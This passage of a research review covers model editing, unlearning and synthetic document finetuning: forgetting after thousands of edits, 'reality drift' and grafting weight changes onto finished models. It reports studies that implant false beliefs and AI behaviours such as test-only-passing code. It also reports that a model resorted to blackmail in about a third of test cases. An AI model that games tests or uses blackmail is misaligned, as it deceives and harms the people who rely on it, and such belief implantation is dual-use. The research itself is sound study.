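| RR | Redirects the model's activity on the target to unrelated directions | Close to the original at large distances |
| PB&J | Removes the target's directions from the model's activity | Close to the original at large distances |
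| GradDiff | Makes the target text less likely and other text more likely | Stays well below the original |
| TAR | Also prepares the model to resist later finetuning | Stays well below the original |

ELM's pattern of damage was nearly the same in four models, so how far the damage spreads seems to depend more on the method than on the model. Earlier evaluations of these methods used MMLU and reported very little loss.

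The methods also removed too little. Accuracy was much higher on questions about the closest topics than on the original exam questions, so the methods probably suppressed particular wordings more than the underlying knowledge. Some of this gap comes from errors in the search system, which ranked a music album as the closest article to the herbicide Agent Orange.

If the same pattern held for the geology model, removing b (the sunken land bridges) might not remove the false belief that the Earth shrank, because that belief is further from b in subject than the true beliefs about the Bering Strait and the fossils.

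### General abilities after thousands of edits

Early methods could not make enough edits to correct a large theory. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, used ROME to make up to 1,000 edits to GPT-J, one after another. At first nearly every edit worked, but the model gradually forgot earlier edits and got worse at ordinary language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit made the model lose almost all the earlier edits and its ability to do the tasks, and new edits stopped working. Such edits left the edited layer about 400 times as far from its original weights as normal edits did.

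Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, trace such collapses to a feedback loop. If C in ROME's formula is the identity matrix, each edit changes the overall size of the weight matrix W by a simple amount:

‖W'‖² = ‖W‖² + (‖v‖² − ‖Wk‖²) / ‖k‖²

Here v is the new output for key k, and Wk is the old one. In the earlier toy example, k has length 1 and the output changes from (1, 2) to (4, 1). Its squared length rises from 5 to 17, so the edit adds 12 to ‖W‖². A larger W makes the optimiser produce larger values of v for later edits, which enlarge W again, and the growth is roughly exponential.

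Their remedy is to rescale every new v to a fixed length, measured on the unedited model. With this change, Llama 3 8B kept most of its scores on language tasks through 20,877 separate edits. With MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two related methods, the scores fell to nearly zero, typically within 4,000 edits. After the rescaled edits, the model preferred the new answer in 98.0% of cases. But its score on neighbouring subjects, which the edits should not have affected, fell from 89.8% to 60.4%, a loss that barely showed in the language tasks. Collapsed models scored about 50% on the same test, so the model had lost about three quarters of its original margin above that level.

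Other methods now handle even longer sequences of edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that several of the most durable editors rescale each edit's gradient using running averages from all the edits so far. These averages become more accurate as edits accumulate, so earlier edits help later ones. The paper's own editor, StableEdit, kept Llama 3 8B close to its original scores on five language tasks through 30,000 edits. After 500,000 edits, it scored 72.4% on the edited facts. The score for facts that should have stayed the same rose from 38.9% to 53.8%, so that score evidently measures something besides preservation. *UltraEdit* (2025), on which StableEdit builds, reports stable editing up to 2 million edits but does not evaluate the edited models' wider performance at that scale.

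Changing fewer of the model's weights, or none, also limits the damage. *EngramEdit* (2026) edits only the stored vectors for selected short sequences of words. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks. *MEMOIR* (2025) keeps its edits apart from the original weights, but the old beliefs remain in the model. After 15,000 edits, it scored 0.87 out of 1 for recalling them and 0.98 for leaving other answers unchanged.

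Editing passages of text into a model seems harder than editing in single facts, and is closer to what correcting a theory would require. *ManiEdit* (2026) reports that 500 such edits with its method lowered Qwen2.5 7B's MMLU score from 70.4% to 64.9%. Two other methods reduced it below 10% within the first 100 edits.

A few hundred corrections therefore no longer have to ruin a model. But these tests mostly use unrelated facts, which are the easiest case. Ma and colleagues proved that successive edits hardly interfere with each other when their gradients are only weakly related. Edits to c, b, s and d would all concern the same continents, so they would probably interfere more.

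### A weaker grasp of what is real

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) can damage a model's knowledge of what exists. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, call this reality drift. They trained Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.3 70B on documents describing an AI model with an unusual behaviour, such as promoting animal welfare or writing code that only passes the tests. Each of the four behaviours had its own training run. The documents also mentioned an invented company, Nexus Research.

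The researchers then asked the model about 146 names unrelated to the training. Some were real, such as Marie Curie and penicillin, some came from fiction, such as Harry Potter and the Death Star, and the rest were made up for the test, such as Orrenhaus Labs. A typical prompt was "Is Orrenhaus Labs real or fictional? It is", and the researchers compared the model's probabilities for "real" and "fictional" as the next word. They averaged over seven phrasings and several system prompts, then subtracted the average for made-up names from the average for real ones.

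This separation was 87.4 points in the original Qwen model and 31.4 after SDF. Almost all of the fall came from higher probabilities for made-up things. On a subset of the names, the average probability of being real stayed at about 91% for real things but rose from 6% to 60% for made-up things. The probability for Harry Potter rose from 1% to 55%, and for the Tyrell Corporation from *Blade Runner* it rose from 3% to 53%.

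These probabilities overstate how often the model treats fiction as real in its own writing. A judge model found that the model's written answers treated fictional things as real in 30% of cases, compared with an average probability of 53%. For made-up things, the written answers and the probabilities were close, at 58% and 60%. A probe of the model's internal activity also showed less separation between the groups after SDF, but mainly because real things looked less real. The model had become worse at telling the groups apart on every measure, but the way it had become worse differed between measures.

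Its preferences also became less definite. Nutter and colleagues had the model choose between pairs drawn from 500 items and estimated P, the probability that it prefers one item to the other. They measured decisiveness as the average of |2P − 1| multiplied by 100, so a coin flip scores 0 and a P of 0.9 scores 80. The model's score fell from 65.3 to 33.4. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found a related problem in models finetuned on narrow material, which contradicted themselves when repeatedly asked for an answer. Adding more reasoning to the training answers didn't fully restore their consistency, though mixing in other data showed promise.

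The amount of drift depends on the training. In a test closer to belief editing, Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen on five false claims, one at a time. One claim was that Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Half of the training data was ordinary text and conversations. The separation fell only from 87.3 to 67.4, but the average score on tests of other abilities dropped from 78.9 to 63.6.

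Starting each document with a tag, as Slocum and colleagues did, also reduces the drift. In the models trained on the four behaviours, the tag lowered belief in made-up things from 58.8% to 27.7%, still far above the original level. The tag also weakened the trained behaviour.

### Grafting

Nutter and colleagues suspect that SDF interferes with post-training, the later stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. To avoid this, they train the pretrained version on the documents, record the change in its weights, and add that change to the finished model. They call this grafting:

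grafted weights = finished weights + Δ

where Δ is the change learned on the pretrained version. Suppose a weight is 1.0 in the pretrained model and 1.4 in the finished one. If SDF moves the pretrained weight to 1.3, Δ is 0.3 and the grafted weight is 1.7.

These are averages over the four behaviours:

| Model | Version | Belief in the invented company | Separation of real and made-up | Decisiveness | Trained behaviour | Other abilities |
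|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Original | 25.1 | 87.4 | 65.3 | 24.5 | 80.7 |
| | Ordinary SDF | 95.1 | 31.4 | 33.4 | 60.9 | 75.1 |
| | Grafted | 98.1 | 69.7 | 44.5 | 53.6 | 77.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Original | 38.5 | 78.0 | 84.8 | 27.2 | 78.6 |
| | Ordinary SDF | 94.8 | 22.6 | 41.6 | 74.6 | 72.7 |
| | Grafted | 97.8 | 66.1 | 73.3 | 42.5 | 72.8 |

Grafting avoided about two thirds of Qwen's reality drift without weakening its belief in the company. On Llama, however, grafting increased the trained behaviour by only 15 points, compared with 47 for ordinary SDF. A second round of training, on conversations, nearly closed this gap. Grafting also did not protect Llama's other abilities.

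To check their explanation, Nutter and colleagues trained a pretrained Qwen model on the documents about animal welfare and then did a small post-training themselves. The model believed in the company with almost no reality drift. Applying SDF after the same post-training caused much more drift and cut accuracy on school mathematics problems from 82% to 3%. A grafted model scored 65% on the same problems. Grafting therefore avoids much of the damage but is not equivalent to teaching the belief before post-training.

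The false claims provide the fairest comparison. Grafting implanted them less strongly than ordinary SDF did (81.8% against 92.8%), so the researchers also tested ordinary SDF models from earlier in training, when they believed the claims about as strongly as the grafted models did. Those earlier models had a separation of 60.3 and scored 66.3 on other abilities, while the grafted models had a separation of 80.5 and scored 78.1 on other abilities.

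Results on other models were less clear. In the finished OLMo-3 32B chat model, grafting preserved almost all of the separation. But the grafted model never treated the invented company and its AI model as real when answering freely, while the ordinary SDF model did so 90% of the time. Grafting may have damaged OLMo less partly because it taught the model less. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion weights, had little reality drift under either method, but its belief in the company was also weaker than in the smaller models.

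Changes learned from conversations transferred poorly at normal strength. Training a finished Qwen model on bad medical advice made 15.0% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. The grafted version gave misaligned answers to 0.13% of those questions, and the researchers had to triple the weight change to reach a rate similar to 15.0%.

Grafting can also avoid the erosion that post-training causes. Other researchers had trained a model with 120 billion weights on documents about good values before its post-training. After post-training, it still resorted to blackmail in 31.5% of test cases, compared with 37% for a model not trained on the documents. Grafting the same change after post-training reduced the rate to 1.2%. Nutter and colleagues didn't train the grafted model further, so they don't know how well the change would last.

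An editor could use grafting to teach the geology model plate tectonics if its pretrained version is available. The documents wouldn't need invented experts, since Slocum and colleagues found that leaving them out made little difference to belief. No one has tested whether a true account that names only real people would cause reality drift.

### Which losses are damage

Suppose the geology model also believes, correctly, that sideways pressure folded the rocks of the Alps. It inferred this from s, because a shrinking Earth would squeeze its crust. If the model has no other reason to believe in the folding, it should give up this true belief along with s. It could regain the belief later by learning that continents collide. But if its training data had also described the folded rocks themselves, the belief would still be justified, and losing it would be damage. Forgetting the Bering land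 bridge would also be damage, because that belief never depended on the false ones.

The principle of minimal change therefore has to allow the losses that follow from a correction and rule out all others, rather than simply minimize the number of beliefs lost. AGM's postulates don't rule out those other losses, since they permit a reasoner to forget almost everything when it accepts one correction. In *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, Rott disputes the common view that theories of belief revision are founded on minimal change, and the related idea that they are founded on giving up the least entrenched beliefs.

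An edit or a removal can damage facts that have no logical connection to its target, because facts share weights, and those with similar keys or gradients tend to change together. A model could also lose its belief in the folded Alps this way, and its answers would look the same as if it had reasoned correctly.

Current benchmarks seldom distinguish the two kinds of ripple effect. Rinberg and colleagues accept that some are unavoidable, because a model can reconstruct a removed fact from harmless ones, while others arise only because two subjects often appear together in the training text. But they measure distance by the similarity between texts, so R(x) averages both kinds. Tests of single-fact editing count any change to a neighbouring subject as an error, and DUMIC's retention scores do the same for nearby facts.

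A tester would have to know what the belief was based on before the edit to classify a loss correctly. Hase and colleagues recommend using questions or probes to check for background beliefs that might explain a surprising conclusion, though researchers rarely do this. Even these checks may not be enough, since two models can give the same answers but differ in which beliefs they hold independently of others.

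One partial solution is to test beliefs clearly unrelated to the edit. Documents about an AI company give no reason to think that Harry Potter exists, so that change is damage. The made-up names are a less certain case, because a model that learns of a company it had never heard of has a slight reason to be less sure that other unfamiliar names are invented.

Comparing methods can help with such cases. The grafted Qwen model believed in the company at least as firmly as the ordinary SDF model did but had far less reality drift, so most of the SDF model's drift did not come from the belief. This reasoning works only if both methods change the belief equally thoroughly, which they may not have done in OLMo.

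An editor could apply the same comparison to the geology model by removing s with several methods. If the model lost its belief in the folded Alps under only some of them, the loss was probably damage. If it lost the belief under all of them, the belief may have depended on s, although every method might have damaged the same shared weights. A model that had correctly given up the belief for lack of support should accept it again when given a description of the folded rocks, but so might a model that had lost it through damage. The editor would therefore have to compare the methods before giving the model that description.
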